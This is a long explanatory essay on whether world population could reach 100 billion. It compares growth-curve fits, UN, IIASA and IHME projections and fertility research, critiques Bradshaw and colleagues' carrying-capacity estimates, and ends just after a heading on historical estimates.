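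Recent data count against this forecast. The curve implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, half the actual rate. Yakovenko fitted it to a World Bank series that stood at 8.06 billion in 2023. At the latest growth rate of 0.9%, that series would pass the predicted peak population in 2026. The predicted fall after 2030 also results largely from the choice of formula, since the curve is symmetrical and must fall as fast as it rose. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the hyperbola so that population levelled off. Yakovenko rejects that version because it requires the yearly increase in people to peak in the year the hyperbola would reach infinity. Kapitza put that year at 2007 and later at 2000, whereas the straight line gives 2030.

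Other fits place the turn much earlier. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues examine the growth rate instead of the total population. They find that the rate followed the 1960 formula from about 1680 to 1966, with the population still becoming infinite in 2026, and has declined since. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, date the switch to around 1970. Their growth rate is e^(Ky) ÷ τ, where y is the population as a multiple of its starting size and τ is again a fixed number of years. As the population grows, this rate rises if K is positive and falls if K is negative. They estimate that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032. If K had stayed positive, the population in their equation could have become infinite as early as 2053.

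Even with growth slowing, Zaccone and Trachenko's equation gives a population of 73.9 billion in 2260 when K is −0.032, which they call clearly unsustainable. The equation matches the total population since 1970 to within 4% but misses most of the slowdown in growth. It implies growth of about 1.3% a year in the mid-2020s, while the actual rate is below 0.9%. They also describe a crisis in which world population halves by 2064, but the steep fall follows from their assumptions that the Earth can support only 2 billion people and that this limit suddenly takes effect.

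All three curves closely follow the population of recent decades but diverge widely afterward. Extended to 2260, Yakovenko's curve gives a little over 1 billion people, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues' gives about 30 billion, and Zaccone and Trachenko's gives 74 billion. None of them includes the number of children women have.

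## Why demographers expect a peak and then decline

Demographers base their projections on the number of children women have, which compound growth curves leave out. In the latest major projections, world population peaks at 9 to 10.3 billion between the 2050s and the 2080s and then shrinks, because fertility falls below replacement level and stays there. Demographers disagree about how soon the peak will come and how steep the decline will be.

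### How a modern projection works

Almost all population projections use the cohort-component method, according to *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014). The method divides a country's people by age and sex and moves each group forward in time. Suppose a country has a million women aged 25 to 29, and 99.5% of them survive the next five years. It will then have 995,000 women aged 30 to 34. If women in their late twenties have 100 births a year per 1,000 women, they will also have about 500,000 babies in those five years, about 244,000 of them girls. The girls who survive will reach their late twenties 25 years later.

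A demographer repeats this for every age group, adds immigrants, subtracts emigrants and moves on to the next five years. The UN does this for 237 countries and areas and adds up the results. The uncertainty comes from the rates of birth, death and migration, which demographers have to assume for every country and every future year. These assumptions matter more further into the future, because most of the people who will be alive in 2100 have not been born yet.

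The UN used to show the uncertainty by raising or lowering fertility by half a child in every country and every period. In IBTimes UK's *Chance of Global Population Stability by 2100 at 30%*, the statistician Adrian Raftery objected that one country might well exceed the forecast by half a child in a given year, but all countries were very unlikely to do so every year. Since 2015 the UN has published probabilities instead. A statistical model estimates how each country's fertility may change, using its own history and that of other countries. A computer then draws thousands of possible futures at random and runs the cohort calculation on each. If population peaks before 2100 in 80% of them, the UN reports an 80% chance of a peak. The 2024 revision of *World Population Prospects* was the first to treat migration this way.

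The resulting probabilities are only as reliable as the model. They account only for the kinds of variation it allows for, so they may not cover a change unlike anything in the past data.

### Why women have fewer children

In a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Fertility and Reproductive Health Economics*, the economist Vogl reviews research on why fertility falls. Researchers have debated four main causes: lower child mortality, the spread of new ideas about family size, social and economic change, and access to family planning. Vogl finds that their disagreements have narrowed over the last half-century.

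When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the number of children they want. This response can be slow, and in Sweden it took about 60 years. But child survival cannot explain why fertility drops from two children to one, since almost all children in rich countries already survive.

Schooling lowers fertility partly through timing, since women who study longer and take jobs tend to marry later. But India's fertility has fallen to 2.0 children per woman even though women there still start families young and relatively few have jobs. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, suggest that Indian parents may be choosing to have fewer children and invest more in each. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, found that fertility began to fall at widely different incomes across countries, especially in the late 20th century,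 and that later transitions were much faster than early ones.

Contraception lets people who want smaller families have them. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, bases its fertility forecasts on women's schooling and on how much of the demand for contraception is met. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* (2024) added child mortality and population density to capture more of the variation between countries. A good statistical fit does not prove that the same factors will determine how low fertility falls once most women have schooling and contraceptives.

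Many people in rich countries blame low fertility on the cost of raising children. Singapore has committed close to S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget year, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). Singapore's fertility fell from 1.24 children per woman a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025. The decline is only weak evidence against the cost explanation, because the new money came after the latest fertility figure, and births might have fallen further without the earlier support.

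Others think that people's aims have changed. In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) attribute the decline mainly to "shifting priorities", with new norms about work, parenting and leisure making parenthood less central to adult life. Surveys support this for parts of East Asia. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300* (Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, 2013) reports that registered residents of Shanghai intended to have an average of 2.04 children in 1983 and 1.07 in 2008. By 2008 most couples there could legally have two. A government body ran the survey, and an earlier test in China found that anonymous answers could be up to half a child higher, but even 1.6 would be far below replacement. In the European Union, by contrast, the share of people who called two children the ideal rose from 52% to 57% between 2001 and 2011. Fertility remained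 near 1.6, so changed ideals cannot be the whole explanation there.

Child survival, schooling and contraception explain fairly well why fertility fell from five or six children per woman to about two. Researchers agree less about why it falls below two, and projections for the next two centuries depend mainly on that further decline.

### Projections to 2100

The UN's latest projections, from 2024, show world population rising to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% in 2013. Since then, fertility has been lower than expected in some of the largest countries, above all China, and the projected total for 2100 has dropped by about 700 million.

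Population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, home to 28% of the world's people, including China, Germany and Japan. In another 48, including Brazil and Iran, it will probably peak by 2054. The remaining 126 include India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, and the UN expects their combined population to grow by 38% by 2054. Nine of them, including Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are likely to double their populations. How high the world's population peaks therefore depends heavily on how fast fertility falls in these countries. Africa's fertility rate is now almost four children per woman, and the UN expects it to drop below three by 2050 and approach two by 2100, according to Our World in Data.

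The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria makes rival projections that also divide people by education. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes the newest set, by the demographer Samir KC. In its central scenario, population peaks around 2080 and is only 2.4% lower by 2100.

IHME projects an earlier peak of 9.7 billion people in 2064, followed by a decline to 8.8 billion in 2100, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and Global Population Projections*. The upper end of the projection's 95% interval is 11.8 billion. The projection dates from 2020 and uses older data than the other two.

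In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) give the lowest recent projection, a peak of about 9 billion people around 2056.

| Projection | Peak, billions | Year of peak | Population in 2100, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 | mid-2080s | 10.2 |
| IIASA, 2026, central scenario | about 10 | about 2080 | about 10 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 | 2064 | 8.8 |
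| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | about 9 | about 2056 | – |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about countries where fertility is already very low. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset et al., 2020), the paper behind IHME's projection, criticises how the UN handled these countries. The UN's model at the time had fertility recovering to about 1.75 in every country below replacement, but the UN estimated that recovery without countries where fertility had stayed low, such as South Korea, Thailand, Canada and Greece. Leaving them out makes recovery look more likely than it is. IIASA's demographers also used 1.75 as the eventual level, but they based it partly on expert opinion and set the date for reaching it at 2200.

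### Why *Terra Incognita* expects an earlier peak

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950. The model splits each country's record into a trend of its own and a component that all countries share, though some respond to it more strongly than others. The shared component peaked in 1978 and has declined since. The country trends now drive the fall in fertility. Of these, 219 point down and none is levelling off. *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that the delayed effect of birth control may explain the 1978 turning point.

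The model gives no sign that fertility has reached a floor, which weakens the case for assuming a recovery. Fertility cannot go below zero, so these trends must eventually level off, but a model fitted to the years of decline contains little information about the level at which they will.

The economists also conclude that world fertility is probably already below replacement. They put the world's replacement level near 2.20 births per woman. The UN's estimate for 2024 was 2.25, so if it was even slightly too high, fertility was already below replacement. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The world has roughly 135 million births a year, so if the UN's figures for all other countries were right, the shortfall would lower world fertility by a little over 1%, to about 2.22. Two more years of decline at the average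 pace since 1990 would then bring it to about 2.16 in 2026.

Their conclusion is therefore plausible. Swanson and Tayman (2025) also think that world fertility is likely already below replacement, and in *The Luxury of Children* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde estimates that it fell below replacement in 2025. In the UN's central projection, that is still about two decades away, but part of the difference arises because the UN defines replacement as 2.1.

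Fertility crossing below replacement level does little by itself to explain a peak of 9 billion. The UN estimates that population momentum alone would bring the total to about 9.6 billion by 2054. A peak of 9 billion requires fertility to fall well below replacement over the next 30 years, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect. They foresee a small rebound as women who postponed births have them, but guess that fertility will stay near one child per woman in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1.5 in northern Europe. They think only very religious societies will sustain 1.8.

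They find that the usual explanations fail because fertility has fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, the groups whose larger families had held up the world average. Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, lists fertility rates of 1.06 in Colombia, 1.44 in Iran and 1.48 in Turkey, all below that of the United States. The economists conjecture that "modernity itself" is responsible. In a society of large organisations and formal qualifications, having a third child requires large sacrifices while having none requires few, and women's position outside the home has changed faster than men's role inside it. Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in circumstances can have a large effect. If every second woman has one child fewer, fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3, and no market force pushes it back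 towards 2.1.

The paper calls the idea speculative. It is hard to test because modernity has reached almost every country, leaving few for comparison. The paper also says that artificial intelligence, or a growing share of high-fertility groups in the population, could change the outcome.

### After 2100

Below replacement level, compounding works in reverse. For 1.6 children per woman, a replacement level of 2.05 and mothers aged 29 on average, the formula for long-run growth gives:

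r ≈ ln(1.6 ÷ 2.05) ÷ 29 ≈ −0.85% a year

At that rate a population halves about every 80 years. The UN's 10.2 billion people in 2100 would become 5.1 billion in 2180, about 4 billion in 2200 and 1.8 billion in 2300. The formula assumes that the age structure has already adjusted to small families. A real decline would start later, because deaths take some decades to catch up with the shortage of births. KC's central scenario, in which fertility settles at 1.75, gives a sense of the error. The formula would take 10 billion people in 2100 down to 3.4 billion in 2300, compared with 4.2 billion in KC's more detailed calculation.

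The UN's 2004 report projected world population to 2300 under low, medium and high fertility. Long Now's *Population projection* summarises the low path as settling at 1.85 children per woman, the medium at replacement level and the high at 2.35. The UN calculated a population in 2300 of 2.3 billion on the low path, about 9 billion on the medium and 36.4 billion on the high. A difference of half a child per woman thus changes the result 16-fold. The medium path levels off only because the UN set fertility at replacement. Even the low path assumed higher fertility than Europe's, which had been under 1.85 for decades.

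Basten and colleagues therefore tried a much wider range of fertility levels. In their scenarios, 13 world regions reach a chosen level by 2030 or 2050, and life expectancy rises to 100. At 1.5 children per woman, the world's population falls below 3 billion by the end of the 22nd century. At 2.25 it reaches 30 billion in 2300, and at 2.5 it reaches 77 billion. The 30 billion is nearly twice the 16 billion that the simpler formula gave for today's fertility, because the detailed scenario also includes population momentum, fewer early deaths and much longer lives.

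Longer lives cannot sustain population growth, because extra years after the age of childbearing add no children. If the number of births is steady, raising life expectancy from 77 to 100 years increases the population by 30%, but only once.

Spears and colleagues followed the UN's 2022 projection to 2100, then assumed that fertility in every country would move towards a common level by 3% every five years. If that level were 1.2 children per woman, the average in East Asia today, the world would have fewer than a billion people by 2340 and half a billion by 2380. The population would then be halving every 40 years, about as fast as it doubled in the mid-20th century. About 120 billion people have been born so far. If fertility stayed below replacement permanently, fewer than 30 billion more would be born, and four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

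They also calculated what would happen if fertility returned to replacement. Population would settle at about 8 billion if the return began in 2125, but at only 2 to 4 billion if it began in 2175 after a period of very low fertility. A later return leaves a smaller population because replacement fertility stops a decline but doesn't reverse it. If women averaged 1.66 children before the return, each year of delay would make the final population about 0.7% smaller.

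None of these scenarios has a probability attached. *Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extended the UN's statistical method to 2300 and revised it with a panel of demographers. *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) gives the median forecast as 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300, with a 95% interval for 2300 of 2.3 to 25.8 billion. The model first put world fertility in 2300 between 1.66 and 2.23 children per woman, but the panel thought the lower bound was too high because many countries were already below it. Raftery and Ševčíková accepted lower values but ruled out a long period at 1.2. They thought people would act before fertility that low shrank the population by about 98% over two centuries.

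This last step is a judgement about human behaviour that past data cannot confirm. Another weakness, which pushes the results the other way, is that the forecast starts from the UN's 2019 figures. These were too high for China in particular, so newer data would probably lower the forecast.

### The chance of reaching 100 billion

Every one of these projections falls short of 100 billion in 2300.

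| Projection | Children per woman in the long run | Population in 2300, billions |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2004, low | 1.85 | 2.3 |
| United Nations, 2004, medium | replacement level | 9 |
| United Nations, 2004, high | 2.35 | 36.4 |
| Basten and colleagues, 2013 | 2.25 | 30 |
| Basten and colleagues, 2013 | 2.5 | 77 |
| Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023, median | below replacement | 7.5 |
| IIASA, 2026, central | 1.75 | 4.2 |
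| IIASA, 2026, high fertility | – | over 15 |

In the probabilistic forecast, the upper end of the interval is 3.4 times the median, and the median is 3.3 times the lower end. These ratios are nearly equal, as they would be in a lognormal distribution. If the whole forecast is lognormal, 100 billion is about four standard deviations above the median on a log scale, and a rough estimate of the chance of reaching it by 2300 is 1 in 50,000.

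Population simulations used in climate economics give similar results. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) extends 10,000 simulated population paths from 2300 to 2500 by reducing each path's growth rate steadily to zero. The median population is 7.3 billion in 2300. By 2500 the paths range from 200 million to 200 billion. If the highest path was still growing by 1% a year in 2300, its population was about 74 billion that year. A few of the 10,000 paths might therefore come close to 100 billion by the end of the 23rd century.

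Models are least reliable in the far tails of their distributions, so 1 in 50,000 is too precise to take literally, and the chance that the model has missed something important is surely larger. The fertility needed to reach 100 billion is easier to judge. If the world had 10.2 billion people in 2100, it would have to grow by 1.14% a year to reach 100 billion by 2300. With few early deaths, that would require about 2.9 children per woman for two centuries. The UN's central projection for 2100 is 1.84.

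### How accurate past projections have been

Demographers have often been wrong, and a sceptic could say that a forecast for 2300 deserves little trust when forecasts for 2100 keep changing. The UN's medium projection for 2100 was about 9.1 billion people in 2004 and about 10.9 billion in 2013. It was still 10.9 billion in 2019, with growth continuing into the next century. The 2022 revision was the first to show a peak before 2100, and the 2024 revision lowered the 2100 figure to 10.2 billion.

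The errors for single countries were much larger. In 2004 the United Nations projected that Nigeria would have 302 million people in 2100 and China 1.18 billion. It now projects about 480 million and 630 million. Fertility in Africa fell more slowly than the UN had expected, while fertility in China fell much further. These errors partly cancelled out in the world total, making it look more accurate than the country projections behind it.

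The UN was also slow to accept that fertility could stay low. Before 2002, its projections assumed that countries' fertility would converge at around replacement level. Basten and colleagues recount that it then switched to 1.85 children per woman, but that the statistical model it introduced a few years later again had fertility settling around replacement. According to *Dimensions of global population projections*, a 2001 article in *Nature* put the chance of a population peak before 2100 at 80–90%, which the UN's own estimate reached only in 2024.

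The forecasting record is better when judged by the stated uncertainty as well as the central figure. In 2014, Raftery and the UN's demographers gave an 80% interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion people for 2100. So far the revised projections, including the current one of 10.2 billion, have stayed within that range, though the actual population in 2100 could still fall outside it.

Revisions to the projected 2100 population have been less than 2 billion people, or about a fifth. Such errors would compound over another 200 years, and the UN's 2004 medium projection and KC's central scenario already differ by a factor of two for 2300. But 100 billion would be 24 times KC's figure, and recent projections of world fertility have mostly erred by expecting too many births.

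Demographers base their models on some 75 years of falling fertility. The failure of the 1960 formula shows the risk of relying too heavily on that pattern, because the models could fail in the same way if families began to grow again everywhere.

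## The view that Earth already holds too many people

Low fertility may keep the world far below 100 billion people, but some ecologists and campaigners think that even today's 8.3 billion is several times too many. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity*, put the sustainable number at about 2.5 billion. Tucker (2020) puts it at 3 billion at best, if everyone is to have a modern industrial standard of living. By these estimates, 100 billion people would be more than 30 times the sustainable number.

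### Living on stored resources

A population can live for a long time on stored resources, like the farmer in Cohen's example whose topsoil was wearing away. Suppose an aquifer holds 200 cubic kilometres of water and rain adds 1 more each year, while farmers pump out 3 a year to grow food for 3 million people. Harvests stay good for 100 years, until the stored water runs out. After that the farmers can pump only 1 cubic kilometre a year, which feeds 1 million. The sustainable carrying capacity was 1 million all along, even while 3 million people lived there.

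People who hold this view think the whole world is in a similar position. Farmers wear away topsoil and drain groundwater, and loggers cut forests faster than they regrow. Above all, people use fossil fuels that took millions of years to form. Natural gas goes into nitrogen fertiliser, and oil powers tractors, pumps and fishing boats. Nater (2026) argues in *How many people can Earth support?* that fossil fuels let humanity overshoot natural limits and reach a population that would have been impossible before industry.

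Better technology does not necessarily help. Bradshaw and colleagues cite an argument by the ecologist William Rees that new technology often makes people more efficient at using a resource without increasing the Earth's capacity, and that this efficiency hides lasting damage to the resource. A stronger pump, for example, would increase harvests by drawing more water from an aquifer, but would also empty the aquifer sooner.

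Proponents of this view have to explain why people on average live longer than ever and why child mortality and extreme poverty have fallen. Bradshaw and colleagues accept these gains but attribute them to fossil fuels, which make up for the loss of living resources but also change the climate. They add that undernutrition rose by about 30% between 2017 and 2021. That period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, so the rise is weak evidence of a lasting reversal.

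The size of the overshoot is hard to establish because it depends on how fast each resource stock is shrinking and what might replace it. Bradshaw and colleagues tried to avoid these uncertainties by estimating capacity from population figures alone.

### How a straight line gives a maximum of 12 billion

They calculated the world population's continuous growth rate r for every year from 1800 to 2023, then plotted it against the population N instead of against time. From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate rose as the population rose, a pattern ecologists call facilitation. There was no clear pattern in the 1950s. From 1962 onwards, the growth rate fell as the population rose.

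For each of the two long periods they fitted a straight line, known in ecology as a Ricker model. With N in billions, the line for 1962–2023 is roughly:

r = 0.0285 − 0.0024 × N

The intercept, 0.0285, is the growth rate that the line gives for a population close to zero. The slope means that each extra billion people goes with growth about 0.24 percentage points lower. For the 8.06 billion people of 2023, the line gives 0.0285 − 0.0193, or about 0.92% a year. Growth stops where r is zero:

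N = 0.0285 ÷ 0.0024 ≈ 11.9 billion

Bradshaw and colleagues estimate a maximum population of 11.66 to 12.40 billion, allowing for uncertainty in the fit. The line accounts for 95% of the variation in growth since 1962. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random errors of up to 1% in the population figures and obtained 11.59 to 13.36 billion. These ranges reflect only scatter in the data, and they depend on the line staying straight well beyond the largest population observed so far.

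Lines fitted separately to seven world regions give maximum populations that add up to between 10.9 and 14.9 billion. Sub-Saharan Africa has the largest share, at 3.2 to 5.2 billion, but its estimate rests on the shortest record, because growth there has slowed with rising population only since 2010.

As a further check, they note that the intercept is close to 3% a year, a theoretical maximum for human population growth if nobody died. The agreement means little, because several developing countries grew faster than 3% a year after the Second World War despite deaths.

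### Where the sustainable 2.5 billion comes from

Bradshaw and colleagues do not consider 12 billion sustainable, because people would reach it by using up natural stocks. To estimate a sustainable number, they looked for the population at which growth was fastest between 1800 and 1949. The highest rate was 1.1%, in 1929–30, and they give the matching population as 2.47 billion.

The date and the population do not match, because the world had a little over 2 billion people in 1930 and did not reach 2.47 billion until around 1949. The estimate of the sustainable population also depends on where the period ends. Growth peaked in 1963, when there were about 3.2 billion people, so including the post-war years would have raised it by almost a third.

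The paper's abstract presents 2.5 billion as a prediction of the model fitted to 1800–1949. But that model's line slopes upwards, so growth never falls to zero as the population rises, and there is no maximum. The figure comes from choosing the year of fastest growth, and nothing in the calculation connects fast growth with sustainability. The paper also says that fossil fuels helped to drive the acceleration, which means that the faster-growing population was also living on stored resources.

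### When the population would reach its maximum

Bradshaw and colleagues expect the world to reach 11.66 to 12.40 billion people between 2067 and 2076. Their own equation gives a much later date. As the population nears the maximum, its growth rate approaches zero, so it climbs ever more slowly and never quite arrives. If K is the maximum, N₀ the population in 2023 and t the number of years since then, the equation produces an S-shaped logistic curve:

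N(t) = K ÷ (1 + A × e^(−0.0285t)), where A = (K − N₀) ÷ N₀

With K at 11.875 billion and N₀ at 8.06 billion, A is 0.473.

| Year | Population, billions | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.1 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 9.7 | 0.51 |
| 2067 | 10.5 | 0.34 |
| 2076 | 10.8 | 0.27 |
| 2100 | 11.3 | 0.14 |
| 2150 | 11.7 | 0.04 |

On this curve, the population does not pass 11.66 billion until the 2130s. Even with the paper's highest intercept and maximum, it reaches only about 11.1 billion in 2076.

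The paper does not explain how its dates were calculated, but a much simpler calculation reproduces them. If the population grew by 82 million people every year from 2023, which is close to the average yearly increase since 1962, it would reach 11.66 billion in 2067 and 12.40 billion in 2076. A constant yearly increase is incompatible with the fitted line, which requires the increase to shrink to zero at the maximum population. One figure caption in the paper gives the dates as 2065 to 2074 instead. The caption is probably left over from an earlier version, *Global human population ended self-facilitation in the 1950s* (Bradshaw, 2024), which has those dates in its abstract.

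The error affects how the result compares with other projections. Bradshaw and colleagues find that their maximum best matches the UN's high scenario and a similar one from IIASA. Solved correctly, their equation stays much closer to the UN's central projection, which peaks at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. After that, the equation gives continued slow growth, while the UN expects decline.

### Does slowing growth show scarcity?

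A line like the one for 1962–2023 can appear even in a hypothetical world with unlimited food, water and energy, if couples choose slightly smaller families over time. In this example, the population is 3.1 billion in 1962 and growing by 2.1% a year, and the growth rate then falls by 0.02 percentage points every year.

| Year | Population, billions | Actual growth, % a year | Growth on a straight line, % a year |
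|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 3.1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1982 | 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| 2002 | 6.1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2022 | 7.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column gives the values on a straight line through the points for 1962 and 2022 on a plot of growth against population. The line fits almost perfectly and reaches zero growth at 11 billion people. An ecologist using the same method would report a maximum of 11 billion for a world with no physical limits. If families kept shrinking at the same pace, this population would peak at 9.3 billion in 2067 and then decline.

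The real data follow much the same pattern. Since 1962 the world has added roughly 80 million people a year, so population has risen at an almost constant pace. Any cause that steadily lowered the growth rate over time would therefore also make the rate appear to fall with population.

P. J. Haubrock makes a related objection in a published comment, that the demographic transition would produce the slowdown. Bradshaw and colleagues answer it in their *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’* (2026). They argue that the transition is a description drawn mainly from western Europe, and that it neither explains why births fall nor predicts a nearly straight line between growth and population over several decades. They are right that the transition is not a cause, but the imaginary world shows that a nearly straight line needs no special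 explanation once growth is falling steadily.

Their better argument is that scarcity can slow population growth without killing anyone. Crowding, the cost of raising children or fear of conflict might lead couples to have fewer children long before food runs out. This would fit the rise in life expectancy throughout the slowdown, which the original paper acknowledges. But the argument depends on why people have small families, which population totals don't show.

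One example in the reply is the contrast between the Indian state of Kerala and Saudi Arabia. Fertility in Kerala was about 1.8 children per woman in 1991, despite modest incomes, while Saudi Arabia averaged 5.78 between 1980 and 2000, despite its wealth. The contrast fits an explanation based on density, since Kerala is crowded and most of Saudi Arabia is empty, but Bradshaw and colleagues attribute Kerala's low fertility to education, public health services and the position of women.

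The order in which regions slowed is also evidence against scarcity as the cause. Growth began to fall as population rose around 1960 in Europe, North America, Latin America and East Asia, but only in 2010 in sub-Saharan Africa. A shortage of food or water should have affected the poorest regions first, since they could least afford to buy what was scarce. Bradshaw and colleagues see the pattern as evidence that development based on fossil fuels ended the earlier acceleration, which would make prosperity the immediate cause of slower growth.

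Shrinking populations offer a more direct test. In the Ricker model, growth depends only on population size, so a population that falls below its maximum should start growing again. Japan's population has been falling for more than 15 years, and its fertility is lower now than when the decline began. A return to growth in Japan, or later in China, would support the model, but neither country shows any sign of it.

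RPI's *Explore World4, a system dynamics model for human population* attributes the whole slowdown since 1960 to a shrinking carrying capacity. The model fits an accelerating curve to population before 1960 and treats the gap between that curve and the actual population as the effect of damaged ecosystems. But people choosing to have fewer children could equally explain the gap, and the fit cannot show which is responsible.

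In their reply, Bradshaw and colleagues say they do not infer from slower growth alone that the world has exceeded its carrying capacity. They also say that "sustainable" in their title does not refer to a fixed physical ceiling. The claim of overpopulation therefore depends on the doubtful 2.47 billion figure and on a separate calculation from the ecological footprint.

### The ecological footprint

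The ecological footprint is the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what people use and absorb their waste. Biocapacity is the productivity of existing cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land. Dividing the footprint by biocapacity gives the number of Earths that humanity is using. Bradshaw and colleagues report that this number passed 1 in 1970 and is now 1.7. According to Cribb in *too many people*, one of them, Mathis Wackernagel, helped originate the Global Footprint Network, which maintains the measure.

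To find a sustainable population, they allow humanity half an Earth:

1.7 Earths used ÷ 0.5 allowed = 3.4

8 billion people ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.35 billion

The calculation assumes that average consumption and its unequal distribution stay as they are today. It also depends on how much of the Earth people leave to other species. Allowing people 0.7 Earths gives a sustainable population of 3.3 billion, and allowing them a whole Earth gives 4.7 billion. In their reply, the authors accept that no estimate of sustainable capacity can be free of value judgements, but say the exact target is unimportant because any figure below one Earth means that there are too many people. That follows at today's consumption, but the choice of target can double the sustainable population, and it also produces the close agreement between 2.35 and 2.47 billion that they present as support.

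Critics object mainly that carbon dominates the measure. About 60% of the world's footprint is the extra forest that would be needed to absorb the carbon dioxide people emit, mostly by burning fossil fuels. Everything else, including food, timber and buildings, comes to roughly 0.7 Earths. If people obtained the same energy without emitting carbon, the measured overshoot would disappear without any fall in population. Even under the half-Earth rule, the sustainable population would rise from 2.35 billion to almost 6 billion.

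Defenders of the footprint reply that carbon dioxide is real waste, that it is building up in the air, and that present living standards depend on the fuels that produce it. The overshoot is therefore real, but its size reflects how people get their energy more than how many people the land can feed.

In other respects the footprint understates overuse. It uses actual harvests to measure both what people take from cropland and what the cropland can produce, so a farm that is losing its soil shows no deficit as long as the harvest holds up. The footprint can miss the draining of an aquifer for the same reason. Bradshaw and colleagues fairly describe it as a minimum condition for sustainability, not a guarantee. It gives little information about the shrinking soils and groundwater with which their argument begins.

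### How much of the damage comes from population

Bradshaw and colleagues also compare population with global temperature. Population statistically accounts for 91–93% of the variation in temperature since 1962, compared with 20–35% between 1850 and 1949. It predicts temperature, emissions and the footprint better than energy use per person does.

Haubrock objected that any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The authors concede this and call the correlations supporting evidence, not proof of cause. They point instead to research using the formula impact = population × affluence × technology, in which emissions often rise nearly in proportion to population when the other factors are held constant.

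The historian of science Naomi Oreskes disputes the emphasis on numbers in Prickly Paradigm Press' *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*. She argues that greenhouse gas emissions, mostly from fossil fuels, are the main driver of climate change, rather than population growth. More than half of the carbon pollution in the atmosphere dates from after 1990.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Doubling the population would roughly double emissions if emissions per person stayed the same, but emissions per person, unlike population, can fall to near zero. Under the formula, a world of 100 billion could keep total impact at today's level only if each person's impact fell by about 92%.

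### Ehrlich's predictions and what happened

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who co-wrote the 2026 paper and died that March aged 93, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The book began, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980.

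Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, in countries including Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. The world's death rate fell from more than 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to about 8 today, and the food supply per person grew by more than a quarter while the population more than doubled. Much of the extra food came from new varieties of wheat and rice, grown with more fertiliser and irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose by about 60% between 1965 and 1970, and the country's population has since grown by more than 900 million.

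Ehrlich did not accept that these events had refuted the book. In 2009, he and Anne Ehrlich suggested that its most serious flaw might have been too much optimism about the future. Their supporters point out that the larger harvests needed fertiliser made with fossil fuels and, in places such as northern India, groundwater that rain does not replace. On this view, farmers postponed the famine by using up these reserves faster.

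That is possible, and the aquifer example shows how. But a prediction that can always be moved to a later date is hard to test, and similar forecasts have failed. In the 1920s and 1930s the biologist Raymond Pearl fitted logistic curves to population figures and calculated a series of maximums for world population, which later exceeded them all. Ehrlich's mistake shows how badly a confident observer can underestimate what farmers will achieve within a few years, though it does not show that soils and aquifers will last.

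The proposed remedies for overpopulation have changed more than the diagnosis. In 1968 Ehrlich was willing to force people to have fewer children if voluntary methods failed. *Gently easing population to 4 billion by 2200 would help people and nature* (Keegan, 2026) proposes a slow decline over almost two centuries. Cafaro, who co-wrote the related journal article, says in *Cutting the global population in half to achieve sustainability* that he and his co-authors want to encourage low birth rates. One annoyed reader responded online that Malthus and Ehrlich had been wrong and that "these idiots are wrong" too.

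The world's population might fall to 4 billion by 2200 without any new policy, because an average of 1.6 children per woman after 2100 would be enough. Even with this gradual decline, more than 8 billion people would need food, water and energy for most of this century, so farming and energy production would still have to become less dependent on resources that can run out.

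## The view that Earth could hold 100 billion people

Several scientists have calculated that the world's land could grow food for more than 100 billion people, and the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that this many could live well. The best evidence for this view is that earlier estimates of the limit, which were based on the technology of their day, proved too low. One estimate from 1945 put the limit at 902 million people on a North American diet. High-income countries alone now have more people than that, and the Earth also feeds 7 billion others.

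### Estimates since 1679

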